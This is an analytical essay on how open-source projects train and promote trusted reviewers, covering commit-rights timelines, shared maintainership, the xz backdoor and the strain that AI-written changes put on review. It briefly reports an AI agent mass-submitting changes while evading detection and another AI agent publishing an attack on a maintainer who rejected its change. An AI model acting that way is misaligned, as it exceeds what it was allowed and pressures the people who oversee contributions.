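A better test than counting useful comments would be to give people at different stages the same set of changes containing known mistakes, and count how many mistakes each person finds. The set could also include a change that works perfectly but conflicts with the project's plans.

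Chromium's OWNERS files and the kernel's MAINTAINERS file could provide better data on each project's reviewers. Both are under version control, so their histories show when each name first appeared. A researcher could measure the time from a person's first change, or first review, to that date. This wouldn't capture the kernel's informal trust, because Lena doesn't record when she stops checking what Mei has reviewed.

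### A range for each meaning of trust

The evidence supports a different range for each meaning of "trusted reviewer". The table includes core contributors for comparison, although that status isn't a form of trust.

| What the person achieves | Typical time for those who succeed | Share who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The commit right | 4 to 12 months from first activity; 15 to 23 months on average at four Apache projects, leaving out the fastest | Under 2% in the median popular project; about 5% at Node.js and 10% at Terraform |
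| Core contributor status | 5 to 14 months, depending on the pattern of activity | 5% to 7% within a year of the first commit |
| Useful reviews of one part of the code | About four reviews, which could take two weeks or a year, with further improvement during the first year | Unknown |
| Ownership of a Chromium directory | At least 3 months after becoming a committer | Unknown |
| A kernel maintainer's reliance on her reviews | Unknown, because nobody records when it begins | Unknown |

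The range for earning commit rights has the best support because it draws on eight projects with different rules. It applies to people who were active enough to succeed, some of whom contributed as part of a paid job. The range for useful reviews is less certain because it comes from engineers at one company, who could already program professionally and had colleagues to ask.

A fully trusted reviewer needs permission, competence and accountability. No study has measured how long it takes to gain all three, so any figure is a judgement. They can develop in parallel, because a contributor can practise reviewing while she builds the record she needs for commit rights. Accountability probably sets the minimum time. If a project merges her first substantial change in her fourth month and someone reports a bug in it eight months later, she will have been there about a year before anyone sees whether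 she comes back to fix it.

An outsider who contributes regularly can therefore be reasonably estimated to take one to two years from first contribution to become a trusted reviewer. An experienced engineer whose employer pays her to work on the project could take as little as six months if the existing reviewers already know her work. A volunteer with two hours a week could easily take more than two years.

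## Ways to promote reviewers sooner, and their risks

If it takes one to two years for a contributor to become a trusted reviewer, a project whose queue is growing today has to wait a long time for help. It can try to shorten the wait by granting review rights early and revoking them if necessary, limiting those rights to a small area, sharing a subsystem among several committers, or mentoring and paying candidates. Projects often combine these methods.

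### Granting rights early

LLVM, a collection of software for building compilers, used to grant commit access to any contributor with a valid reason for wanting it. In *DeveloperPolicy*, Dionne (2025) commented on a draft of a slightly stricter rule that would let people apply once the project had merged three of their changes.

The kernel's graphics developers ask for a little more in drm-misc, a shared tree for the core graphics code and many small drivers. Their *Commit Access* guide offers commit rights to contributors who request them, have 5 to 10 non-trivial patches in the tree, discuss their work with others and intend to keep contributing. Applicants don't need to have reviewed anyone else's patches. The guide also tells maintainers to encourage applications, because junior contributors tend to underestimate their skills.

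Suppose the mapping library makes a contributor a committer after 3 months instead of 12. If she reviews for six hours a week, the project gains about 234 hours of review in those nine months, enough for 312 changes at 45 minutes each. It gains no review capacity if she only merges her own approved changes, which another committer could do with a click.

The risk is that she misses more faults. Suppose 30 of the 312 changes contain a serious fault, and an experienced reviewer would miss 20% of them while she misses 40%. Six more faults then reach the main code. (The percentages are invented, since there is little evidence on how much worse reviewers do when they are promoted early.) A committer can undo a bad merge in minutes, but only after somebody notices the fault, and by then users may have installed the faulty code.

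The threat of revocation doesn't deal with this problem very well. Nikula (2018), in *doc*, proposed rules for i915, the kernel's driver for Intel graphics chips. A committer could lose her rights for repeatedly pushing patches without review, ignoring a clear rejection or skipping the automated tests. Maintainers can see all of these in the records, but they can't see there that a reviewer who follows every rule is missing half the faults. To discover that, an experienced reviewer would have to reread a sample of the other reviewer's approvals. Nikula preferred a high threshold for new committers, arguing that it would be "much easier to start strict and relax the requirements later".

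It is also becoming easier to get a few changes merged. In February 2026, an AI agent under the name Kai Gritun proposed 103 changes in 95 repositories within two weeks, and important projects merged several of them, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*.

### Granting rights over a small area

A project can promote a contributor sooner if they only have to know one part of the code. If about four reviews are enough to learn that part, as at Microsoft, a contributor might be able to judge changes to the mapping library's file-reading code within weeks. If 16 of the library's 80 weekly changes affect only that code, two such reviewers working six hours a week could handle all 16.

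Chromium's review software enforces limits of this kind, while the i915 developers mostly rely on rules. Their *drm-intel Committer Guidelines* restrict committers to the driver's directory and to one branch, a separate line of development within the repository. Under Nikula's proposal, a committer who kept pushing patches to other branches could lose commit rights.

Narrow rights keep an inexperienced reviewer away from code she has never read, but a small area may not be safe. The file-reading code has to handle files from strangers, so one fault there might do more damage than 50 mistakes in the documentation. It makes more sense to start new reviewers where faults do little harm and are easy to notice than where there is little code. Small areas can also come to depend on one or two people, as in Chromium.

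### Sharing a subsystem

In most of the kernel, one or two maintainers apply every patch to their subsystem's tree. If Lena is the only maintainer and goes on holiday, Dana's patch waits, even if Mei has already reviewed it. The i915 developers changed this arrangement in 2015. In *(group) maintainership models* (2016), Intel engineer Daniel Vetter wrote that they now had two maintainers "who take the blame" and 15 people who could push patches.

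The 15 committers help with reviews and apply patches that have passed review. The two maintainers send the collected patches upstream, deal with other subsystems and answer to other kernel developers for mistakes. A candidate can therefore start applying patches before she is ready to represent the whole driver.

In *Scaling open source communities*, Tan, Zhou and Fitzgerald (2020) studied how this model affected i915. They examined the pressure on maintainers, latency, complexity and quality assurance, and interviewed the driver's maintainers. They found that the maintainers' burden fell significantly and that the model could accommodate more committers. Xin Tan's 2018 summary of a draft, *Ask for your comment for our research*, gives more detail. The busiest maintainer did a smaller share of the reviewing, reviews took less time, maintainers were less overworked, and the network of people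 reviewing each other's patches became simpler.

On quality, the summary reports that the driver's developers enforced review strictly, which doesn't measure how many bugs they let through. The study also covers only one subsystem, and Tan, Zhou and Fitzgerald link its success to thorough testing before patches go in, strict review, and tools that simplify the work and prevent errors. The study therefore supports sharing a subsystem with those precautions in place, but provides little evidence of what would happen if an overworked maintainer gave 15 people commit rights without them.

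Vetter's counts of self-commits, patches that their own authors applied, offer a partial check on quality. According to Pinheiro and Meirelles's *Understanding Group Maintainership Model in the Linux Kernel Development*, self-commits made up 40% of patches in the graphics subsystem, which includes i915, and under 30% in the kernel overall. But more than 80% of the graphics self-commits had a recorded review, compared with 40% elsewhere. So fewer than 8% of all graphics patches were unreviewed self-commits, while the figure for the rest of the kernel could be as high as 18%. Review varied within the graphics subsystem, however. In the comments on *Vetter* (2018), an article on the Linux news site LWN, he said that patches to several of the smaller graphics drivers were mostly unreviewed self-commits.

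A recorded review may also be poor. Nikula, who helped maintain Intel's i915 driver, insisted in 2018 that nobody could push unreviewed patches and that anyone who bypassed the rules would soon lose their status. He said that if the driver had to rely on outside reviewers, either its development would stop or it would have to loosen its rules. Belloni, a kernel developer at another company, replied that outsiders had to take Nikula's word for how well Intel's developers reviewed each other. He also thought that subsystems with many small drivers couldn't copy the rule, because they had no way to get outside reviews.

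New i915 committers now need at least 25 merged patches and 25 reviews of other people's merged patches, most of them non-trivial. Someone who manages one of each per week could qualify in about six months, and the maintainers would then have 25 examples of their reviewing. Nikula's proposal also counted "rubber-stamping reviews" against a candidate.

The model takes some effort to introduce. Nikula's proposal limited how many committers could join at once, because newcomers need time to learn the tools and someone to help them. In the kernel's media subsystem, which handles cameras and video, regular contributors got commit rights only after automated tests had improved. By 2017, the graphics developers had extended the model to their core code and many small drivers, according to *Commit Rights in the DRM Subsystem* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2017). But Tan, Zhou and Fitzgerald recommend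 it only for overloaded subsystems that already have trustworthy candidates. A maintainer may have no one to share commit rights with if nobody else contributes regularly.

### Mentoring and paying candidates

Projects without enough candidates can try to recruit and train them. Google Summer of Code and the Linux Foundation's LFX Mentorship pair newcomers with mentors for about three months. Hacktoberfest and 24 Pull Requests have no mentors and use game-like rewards to encourage a short burst of contributions.

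In *Same Project, Different Start*, Ouf and Guizani (2026) tested whether people who arrive through these four events do better than others. They matched 2,001 of these newcomers, across 330 projects, with people who had joined the same project independently and written between half and one and a half times as many commits. Everyone in both groups had written at least three commits. They identified core contributors by the same 80% rule as *Do Good, Stay Longer?* and treated anyone inactive for more than five months as having left.

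| Outcome | Joined through an event | Joined independently |
|---|---|---|
| Became a core contributor | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Median time to core status, for those who reached it | 7.5 months | 9.0 months |
| Median time before leaving | 8.2 months | 4.8 months |

The odds of becoming a core contributor were 1.31 times as high for the event group, which amounts to about 25 extra core contributors per 1,000 newcomers. Of the newcomers from mentored events, 14.0% became core contributors, compared with 10.6% from the other events.

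Mentored newcomers stayed for a median of 5.9 months, compared with 9.8 months for people from the unmentored events. The mentoring programmes last about three months, so roughly half the mentees had left within three months of finishing. Ouf and Guizani suggest that mentees come to depend on their mentors, but acknowledge that part of the gap arises because the 5.9 months includes every mentee, while the 9.8 months includes only people who continued after their event.

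The matching couldn't account for experience or motivation, so the events may have attracted people who would have done well anyway. It could also have hidden some of the benefit if the researchers matched people on all the commits they ever wrote, because that would remove any gain from mentors getting people to write more commits.

The newcomers in Ouf and Guizani's study aren't typical of Google Summer of Code participants either, because the study included only people whose first contribution came through an event. *Empirical Analysis of Pull Requests for Google Summer of Code* (2024) found that 70.7% of 2,456 participants had already contributed to their project before the programme, and 63.5% contributed afterwards.

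They also advise maintainers to look for people who are active every week during their first 12 weeks. Such people stayed for a median of 13 months, compared with 8 months for those who began with a burst of activity. These results are hard to reconcile with the table. The paper gives core rates of 21% to 25% for the 3,509 people whose activity it could classify, which would mean at least 750 core contributors, but the rates in the table imply about 434 in the whole study.

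Earlier research is mixed. Ouf and Guizani cite one study in which Google Summer of Code increased continued participation, but that study had no matched comparison group. In another study they cite, people who went through Mozilla's onboarding programmes were half as likely to stay long-term.

Mentoring also uses time that could go to reviewing. Suppose a mentor spends five hours a week for 12 weeks on each newcomer, so that 100 newcomers take 6,000 hours. If mentoring raises the number who become core contributors from 10 to 14, each extra one takes 1,500 hours, or about five years of reviewing at six hours a week. The mentees also contribute code, which offsets some of that time. Still, a project short of reviewers would probably do better to mentor people who already contribute and teach them reviewing directly, as Chromium's shadow reviews do.

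Google Summer of Code pays its participants, so the study can't separate the effect of mentoring from the effect of pay. Pay mainly lets people spend more hours reviewing. Someone paid to review for 20 hours a week gets about as much practice in 15 weeks as a volunteer reviewing for two hours a week gets in three years. Working for a company was associated with faster promotion at Terraform, but not at Node.js. Even a full-time reviewer can't show in 15 weeks that she will answer a bug report eight months after a merge, and her pay may have stopped by then.

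### Promoting too early and promoting the wrong person

A project that promotes an honest person too early gets a reviewer who misses faults by accident. She has no reason to behave differently once she has commit rights, so her past work is a fair guide to her future work. She improves with practice and will usually help repair the damage.

A patient attacker may be an excellent reviewer, because a good record is how he gets access. More practice only makes him more convincing. The effort that puts off casual contributors doesn't deter him, since access to the computers that use a library may be worth a year of useful work.

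This happened to xz, a widely used file compression library that Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how an attacker using the name Jia Tan gained Collin's trust.

| Date | What happened | Months since the first patch |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch | 0 |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin merges the first commit that names Jia Tan's account as its author | 3 |
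| 22 April to 22 June 2022 | Other accounts press Collin to merge patches faster and hand over the project | 6 to 8 |
| 29 June 2022 | Collin calls Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already" | 8 |
| 30 November 2022 | Collin lists Jia Tan as a maintainer | 13 |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan merges changes directly, so must have commit rights by now | 14 |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan makes a first release | 17 |
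| 23 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds the malicious code | 28 |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a developer outside the project, reports it privately | 29 |

Most of the pressure came from two accounts, named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens. Kumar complained that patches took years and that "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, then added that "the community desires more" and suggested passing the project on. Cox thinks the accounts were probably fakes created to give Jia Tan more control. Collin maintained the project alone, so he had no colleague to ask whether the complaints were reasonable.

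No review or promotion rule exposed the attack. Freund came across it inadvertently, as The Intercept (2024) reported.

### Would slower promotion have stopped the attacker?

Collin promoted Jia Tan after 14 months, which is longer than the typical wait of 4 to 12 months for commit rights. The attacker then waited about 14 more months before adding the malicious code. If xz had required two years of contributions, Jia Tan would still have qualified in October 2023, four months before the attack. Only a minimum of more than 28 months would have blocked the attack on the day it began, and the attacker might have waited longer. A minimum that long would also have delayed most honest volunteers.

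A participant in LLVM's discussion of commit criteria objected on similar grounds to requiring a minimum number of contributions. They said such a rule might put off less confident newcomers, while a sophisticated attacker could easily fix a few bugs meant for beginners and then apply for commit access.

Delaying promotion does have some value, because each extra month makes an attacker do more work and gives circumstances time to change. On 29 February 2024, a developer of other software proposed that it stop loading xz in a place the attack appears to have depended on, and that project merged the change five days later. A delay of a few months might therefore have ruined this plan. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* argues, however, that an attacker who found one route closed would have chosen another.

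A fixed minimum might also have let Collin tell the people pressing him by email that the rules didn't allow him to promote anybody yet. But he would then have worked alone for longer, and that was the weakness they exploited. The xz case is at least as good an argument for promoting honest helpers sooner, so that no maintainer has to decide on a promotion alone. A second maintainer isn't enough by itself, though. By the end xz had two maintainers, as the Linux kernel documentation recommends, and one of them was the attacker.

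### Safeguards that don't depend on waiting

Requiring two approvals works well against honest mistakes. If the new reviewer misses 40% of serious faults, the experienced one misses 20%, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 8%. The real figure is probably higher, because the two may skip the same difficult part. The experienced reviewer also still has to read every change in full, so the project can't review any more code than before. A reasonable compromise is to require a second full review only for code where a fault would do serious harm.

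A second approval helps against an attacker only if the other reviewer is honest and looks closely. Collin would have had to check all of Jia Tan's changes, but he wanted help because he lacked time. An attacker could also control both accounts. Approvals for changes don't cover a release package if the person who builds it can add unreviewed files, as Jia Tan did.

A project can close that gap with narrow rights, by granting the right to commit separately from the right to release. Jia Tan ended up with both on xz, as well as access to incoming bug reports and control of the project's web page. Apache separates the two rights by requiring three votes from a project's management committee for each release. The voters still have to check the package, and a project like xz has nobody to supply the other votes.

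Removing unused rights reduces the risk from former experts who still have access and from anyone who steals their passwords. As of February 2024, 1,798 people had commit access to LLVM, and a proposal called *RFC2* would have moved 731 of them (41%) to a role without it. They could have regained access by asking, without meeting any criteria. LLVM explains its policy by saying that inactive accounts with a lot of access are at greater risk of compromise. Expiry causes honest people little inconvenience, but it wouldn't have affected Jia Tan, who was the most active person on xz.

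Identity checks more directly target an attacker who invents colleagues. The media subsystem's 2024 plan, *MS2024 Multi Committer*, requires a candidate to meet one committer in person, have at least one sign her cryptographic key to vouch that it is hers, and sign a committers' agreement. These checks make it harder for one person to pose as several, and for someone a project has caught to return under a new name. They wouldn't stop a government from sending a real employee, and they exclude some honest people who can't travel or need to stay anonymous.

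The media developers also discuss promotions off the public mailing list, so that nobody can pressure the maintainers. Collin could have ignored the public emails, but he had no other maintainer to discuss the candidate with.

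## What AI-written changes do to the ladder

Few projects will face an attacker as patient as Jia Tan, but popular projects can expect a steady supply of AI-written changes. Reviewing these changes takes time that reviewers would otherwise spend on candidates. The changes also make it harder to tell who is a good candidate, so even a project with enough reviewing time would still have to work out whom to promote.

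### Less time for candidates

Suppose the mapping library's ten reviewers have 60 hours a week between them. They spend 45 hours reviewing 60 changes, at 45 minutes each, and the other 15 training candidates, for example by discussing shadow reviews. Then 100 AI-written changes a week start to arrive. If the reviewers can reject each one after six minutes, that takes ten hours and leaves five for candidates. If 20 of the new changes look good enough to need a full review, those 20 alone take all 15 hours.

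Reviewers will probably cut training first, because authors complain about slow reviews but nobody complains when a reviewer goes untrained. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports that organisers of community events such as unitaryHACK say unverified AI-generated contributions have moved maintainers' time from mentoring to reviewing. But projects can't just ignore newcomers to save time. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) points out that projects need new people to replace lost knowledge and become future maintainers.

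### What a tidy change is worth as evidence

A tidy, tested change used to be a costly signal of understanding. Some invented figures for the mapping library show how much evidence disappears with the cost:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers a month | 30 | 100 |
| Newcomers who understand the code | 20 (67%) | 25 (25%) |
| Tidy changes from people who understand the code | 18 | 25 |
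| Tidy changes from everyone else | 2 | 71 |
| Share of tidy changes whose authors understand the code | 18 of 20 (90%) | 25 of 96 (26%) |

Before AI, seeing a tidy change raised the chance that its author understood the code from 67% to 90%. With AI, it raises the chance from 25% to 26%. People who understood the code used to be 4.5 times as likely as others to send a tidy change, and now they are only slightly more likely to. Statisticians call this multiple the likelihood ratio, and evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the chance at all. The library now gets five more competent newcomers a month, but its maintainers can't identify them by how tidy their code is.

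Something similar may be happening in real projects. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) found that newcomers' descriptions of their changes grew 57% longer over the study period, while the share of their changes that projects merged kept falling. The measurable features of a first submission didn't predict whether the project would merge it. But length is a crude measure of care, and merge rates can also fall because reviewers are busy.

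### Apache DataFusion in 2026

Apache DataFusion, a library that other programs use to query data, had both problems in 2026. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that the project had about 300 open changes in the summer and 500 by mid-October, so about 200 more changes arrived than the project merged or closed. Reviewing 200 changes at 45 minutes each would take one reviewer 25 weeks at six hours a week.

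The number of people opening their first DataFusion change each month also more than tripled from June to October, but the number of potential reviewers may not have grown as much. Lamb, who helps maintain DataFusion, thinks most of the newcomers had typed a short prompt into an AI coding agent and hardly checked the result. He infers this from how the accounts behaved. One opened 12 changes in under three hours, several sent changes to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some had submitted over 500 changes. He still believes most of these people meant well. He doesn't report how many of the new authors came back, which would be the best guide to how many were real candidates.

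Lamb used to review newcomers' changes first because DataFusion needed people to write code, and he saw helping them learn as an investment in the community. By October, new changes took so much of his time that existing members of the community often waited weeks for him (Lamb, 2026, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*). He blames this partly on his own habit of starting too many things at once. Those existing members are closest to promotion, so the volume of new changes may be delaying the people who could help handle them.

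He says he used to see the effort of learning DataFusion, its programming language and its procedures as a sign of commitment, and felt he owed a review to anyone who had made it. Now many changes arrive with a long description of the code and little about the problem it solves. When he asks a question, he often gets what looks like an unedited AI answer within minutes.

That makes his reviews less useful as training. Apache DataFusion asks reviewers to improve the contributor's understanding as well as the code. If a contributor only passes messages between the reviewer and an AI system, neither of them learns much. Lamb says he could work with the AI himself.

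### Limits on what people may send

DataFusion now limits contributors without write access to three open changes at a time, not counting drafts. Lamb argues that this makes people choose the changes that matter most to them and explain why, which helps him decide where to spend his time. The limit restores a little of the effort that contributing used to take. It would have stopped the account that opened 12 changes in under three hours, and an honest beginner is unlikely to need more than three at once. But it doesn't reduce the reviewers' work when a large number of people each send one change.

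Apache DataFusion has also tightened its rules on AI agents. According to its *contributor guide*, the project welcomes AI-assisted changes with "meaningful, task-specific human supervision" but refuses unreviewed "AI dumps" and contributions from fully autonomous agents. Maintainers can't see whether anyone supervised an agent, so they have to judge from its behaviour. A script helps them label people as a "Prolific Author", and Lamb closes changes from people with that label much sooner if they ignore his comments or paste an agent's reply.

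An AI agent called MJ Rathbun objected to such rules after Scott Shambaugh, a US maintainer, declined its change. In a post attacking him, the agent argued that open source should judge contributions "on their technical merit, not the identity of the contributor", according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The argument is somewhat persuasive for a single bug fix, since a correct fix helps users whoever wrote it. But a project also reviews newcomers' changes to find its future reviewers, and time spent teaching an unsupervised agent doesn't produce one. The project would also have nobody to hold accountable if the fix turned out to be wrong.

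Lamb now asks for revisions much more often, even when someone else has already approved a change. These revisions can greatly improve the code. One change began with more than 1,200 lines and had 191 when DataFusion merged it, which made its effect much easier to see. In another case, Lamb asked the author to read the AI's long comments and explain them in their own words, and after a few rounds the change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. But each round took more of Lamb's time.

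In December, the number of open changes was still climbing. It might have climbed faster without the new rules, but Lamb doesn't expect it to come down.

### The newcomer's chicken-and-egg problem

In his October post, Lamb listed the changes he would review first. He put changes from people who use the software at the top, because these users can judge whether a change is useful and will keep working on it until it is right. Changes from past contributors come next, since he already knows their work. He then listed changes that other contributors have approved, and changes from GitHub accounts that are over a year old and have a reasonable history in other projects.

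Lamb admits that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem, because newcomers need reviews to build a record and now need a record to get reviews. He says he is "confident that motivated contributors will find a way."

Newcomers still have some ways in. An engineer who uses DataFusion at work goes straight to the top of the list, even with her first change. A newcomer who doesn't use it can ask another contributor to review her work first. Students with new GitHub accounts who want to learn by contributing lose the most. Lamb thinks students now learn better from AI tools than from overworked maintainers. Even if he is right, the project never gets to know a student who learns that way, so its committee won't elect her.

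Relying on motivation has some merit, because persistence still takes effort and a person who keeps trying for months may well come back to fix a bug. But maintainers see only the people who found a way, so their experience will tend to confirm Lamb's confidence no matter how many others gave up. Persistence also depends on free time and self-confidence. A capable beginner who hears nothing for six weeks may conclude that her change was bad, particularly if the kernel's graphics maintainers are right that junior contributors tend to underestimate their skills.

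If a trusted reviewer takes one to two years to develop, a project that neglected good newcomers in October 2026 would also not notice a shortage of reviewers until late 2027 or 2028. DataFusion could detect any harm sooner by checking whether first-time authors who arrived after the new priorities are less likely to get a second change merged than those who arrived before.

Lamb still wants to help people develop. In December, he planned to give most of his attention to those who use DataFusion and want to understand it better. That seems a reasonable way to use limited time, provided the project leaves some of it for people who can't yet show that they fit this description.

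Projects can help honest beginners with little effort by telling them what went wrong. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, describes how Django, a toolkit for building websites, automatically closes changes that break its contribution rules and explains how to fix them. Wiles, who sits on Django's steering council, says this is working surprisingly well. Beginners get instructions at once, and no reviewer has to write them. He also recommends Hashimoto's Vouch system for deciding who may open changes, with small hurdles at first. A newcomer without a record would then need one person to vouch for her, but she would still have to get that person's attention.

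### How typical is DataFusion?

Lamb's posts are one maintainer's account of a busy project. A Linux Foundation survey published in October 2026 is broader but less precise. It covered 234 contributors and maintainers, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* ("AI slop" usually means low-quality AI-generated work).

In the survey, 59% of maintainers said that contributions had increased since the rise of generative AI, and 69% did on large projects (ITmedia, *「PRの25％はゴミコードだが、生成AIはOSS参加の障壁を下げた」 疲弊するメンテナンス現場に生じた“摩擦*). *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports that on projects with more than 50 contributors, 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews, and burnout had replaced code quality as their main concern. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming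 changes were slop, or 31% on large projects. Carter describes these changes as both low-quality and AI-generated, while Help Net Security describes them as "low quality or AI-generated", which would also include good AI-written changes and bad human-written ones.

The percentages are estimates by people who chose to take part. The Linux Foundation (2026) advertised the survey in its June newsletter and offered a discount on training courses to people who completed it. Maintainers annoyed by AI-written changes may have been more likely to answer. The groups within the sample are also small. If 60 respondents maintained large projects, the true figure behind that 64% could lie between about 52% and 76%, even with random sampling.

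*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) gives a very different picture, based on what maintainers did. It covers changes in 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories that had "slop" or a similar term in the title or a label. Removing 173 false matches left 1,786 changes, dating from July 2024 to July 2026. Only 76 repositories had any. Transformers, an AI library, and Click, a library for building command-line programs, supplied about 42% of the total. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed at about that level for two months.

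The survey and the study are compatible, because most maintainers who receive slop don't label it. Raskin and colleagues would have counted a project as unaffected if it used only DataFusion's "Prolific Author" label. They therefore treat their count as a minimum. The study surely understates the problem and the survey may well overstate it, so the true extent lies somewhere in the wide gap between them. Both suggest that the burden falls most heavily on well-known projects.

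*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed all incoming changes to 294 repositories, flagged or not. According to Raskin and colleagues' summary, it found more changes and lower merge rates in 2025. The merge rate also fell for one-time contributors relative to everyone else. This fits Lamb's impression that many of the new authors aren't potential members of the community.

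The flagged changes also show why a change's appearance has become a poor guide to its quality. The median flagged change had one commit and altered two files, the same as in a study of 166,884 changes from before AI coding tools. Two thirds of the flagged changes were linked to a reported issue, as a careful contributor's would be. Maintainers gave a failed build as a reason for rejecting or flagging only 42 of them. They called 92 pointless and 76 duplicates, and said that 122 didn't make sense. A reviewer has to know the project to recognise most of these faults. Maintainers merged only 0.6% of the flagged changes, but this is weak evidence about AI-written changes in general, since few people would label a change as slop and then merge it.

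Raskin and colleagues note that maintainers may also mistake an inexperienced person's work for an AI's. For 117 changes, the only reason a maintainer gave was that the change looked AI-generated. Maintainers gave no reason at all for another 439, most of them in the two heavily affected repositories. About 4% of authors protested. The others may have known that the maintainer was right, but a discouraged beginner might also leave without protesting. Maintainers closed half of the changes they refused within about six and a half hours, which saves reviewers' time but gives them little chance to teach.

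### Does AI also produce better newcomers?

AI helps people start contributing. In the Linux Foundation survey, 71% of maintainers agreed that it lowers the barrier to contributing, and the same share of contributors said it made them more willing to work on projects with unfamiliar languages or code. Among contributors, 61% said they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before sending it, while only 5% reported little or no checking. People who send unchecked changes to many projects are probably less likely to fill in a 15-minute survey, so the true share who do little or no checking may be higher.

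It is less clear whether these people learn what a reviewer needs to know. *Artificial Intelligence in Open Source Software Engineering* (2026) proposes AI mentors to answer newcomers' questions, check their code against a project's standards and suggest a suitable human mentor, but its case for them doesn't rest on a measured gain in promotions. Harlan Wilton, a maintainer interviewed by Information Age, said that using agents had given him a much deeper understanding of programming concepts, though he wondered whether he was "opting out" and just trusting them. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* cites a randomised study in which developers had to learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI assistance did worse afterwards on tests of comprehension and debugging, which reviewers use constantly.

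Coding agents could also take over the simple tasks that projects set aside for beginners, so fewer people would practise on them. Maintainers in the survey seem to expect more teaching. Carter reports that 46% said AI increased the need to mentor new contributors and 22% said AI reduced it, though ITmedia gives the second figure as 32%.

The quality of AI-assisted work can improve quickly. In 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, said the project was overwhelmed by slop in its security reports. By April 2026, according to Help Net Security, he said that curl no longer got such reports and was receiving "an ever-increasing amount of really good security reports", almost all of them produced with AI's help. Better AI may not be the only reason. Raskin and colleagues cite a January 2026 news report that curl was ending its bug bounty programme, which paid people for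 finding security holes. Without that money, people had less reason to send junk reports.

Better contributions help users, but they can take up more of a reviewer's time. The mapping library's reviewers needed ten hours to reject 100 bad changes at six minutes each. If all 100 deserved a full review, they would take 75 hours, more than the reviewers have in total. Better AI wouldn't make it easier to identify candidates either, because the more reliably it writes good code, the less reviewers can learn from that code about the person who sent it.

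### What could replace code as evidence

A candidate's reviews are the most direct alternative, because reviewing is the job she would be promoted to do. Suppose a newcomer to the mapping library comments on ten queued changes before a trusted reviewer reads them. The reviewer can compare her comments with his own, as in Chromium's shadow reviews. If her comments are good, they also save him some work.

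Because she could paste in an AI system's comments, the project can run an AI reviewer itself and give her credit only for what she adds. She might point out that a change duplicates one from last year, or that users of an older file format depend on the behaviour it removes. An AI system with access to the project's history could find some of these problems too, so the project would have to keep checking what its own tools miss. Another person's approval is also weaker evidence than it used to be, since Lamb suspects that some maintainers now approve changes solely because an AI agent did.

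Many projects instead ask authors to explain their changes. A draft of DataFusion's AI policy said authors should understand the core ideas "end-to-end", defend the design in review, and point out what they had assumed or didn't know. Apache Wayang's *Guidelines for AI-assisted Contributions* tell people not to submit code if they can't explain why it works.

Written explanations have the same weakness as code, because an AI system can produce them in seconds. Icechunk's *ai policy* gives "This is what Claude came up with" as an example of an unacceptable description. One of its acceptable examples is a statement that the author reviewed the changes thoroughly and understands them well, but anybody can type that. Gharehyazie and colleagues found that messages predicted promotion better than patches did, but that finding comes from a time when people wrote their own replies.

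A conversation is harder to fake. A reviewer could spend 15 minutes on a call asking why the library reads a file twice and what would break if it didn't. Calling 100 newcomers a month would take 25 hours, so it makes more sense as a check on a few people close to promotion. Some good candidates would find a call difficult because of their English, time zone or nerves. They could instead do a small follow-up task without AI, as *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* suggests, though a project can't easily supervise that remotely.

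Lamb's top criterion is whether someone uses the software, which is better evidence of accountability than of competence. Someone whose company makes its maps with the library will suffer if a bad change gets in, and she will probably still be around eight months later. She also knows which problems matter to users, but she may still miss a fault in a stranger's code. The criterion also favours people whose employers already use the software.

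Anyone can claim to be a user, so a project should ask for details that are useful in themselves, such as the file that caused the crash or timings from a real workload. Even these can be fake, and Afroz and colleagues quote a practitioner who received AI-generated screenshots of an interface that didn't exist. But a maintainer can at least run the library on the file and see whether it crashes.

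The mapping library's maintainers could therefore use these kinds of evidence at different stages. They could look first at changes from people who supply a real file or a reproducible problem. If those people respond well, the maintainers could invite them to review other people's changes, and save the calls for the few they are thinking of promoting. A student who doesn't use the library could start with reviews instead, which wouldn't add another change to the queue.

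## How far AI tools can extend each reviewer

Help Net Security reports that three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey said AI tools help them vet incoming changes, usually by summarising a change or looking for errors in its logic. A reviewer has to find faults, judge whether the project wants the change, and answer for it later, so how much AI helps depends on which of these tasks are left to a person.

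| How the project uses the tool | Who finds faults | Who judges whether the project wants the change | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool summarises or checks a change, and a person reviews it in full | The person, with help | The person | The person |
| The tool writes a first review, and a person confirms it | Mostly the tool | The person, if she looks beyond the tool's comments | The person |
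| The tool's approval is enough to merge | The tool | The tool, or nobody | Nobody, unless the author or a maintainer takes it on |

A project can drift towards letting an AI tool approve changes alone without deciding to. Michael Neale, a maintainer, told Information Age that he treats GitHub's Copilot as a partner and weighs its comments alongside people's. He added that Copilot helps to finish a review "when maybe there isn't another human around to approve".

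### The reported time savings

In the survey, people who use AI said it cuts their review time by more than 40%. If the mapping library's ten reviewers saved 40%, a 45-minute review would take 27 minutes, and they could handle 133 changes a week instead of 80.

The survey collected estimates, though, and few people time their reviews with and without a tool. Respondents also reported smaller time savings on harder work, and roughly a fifth of developers said AI slows them down on very complex tasks.

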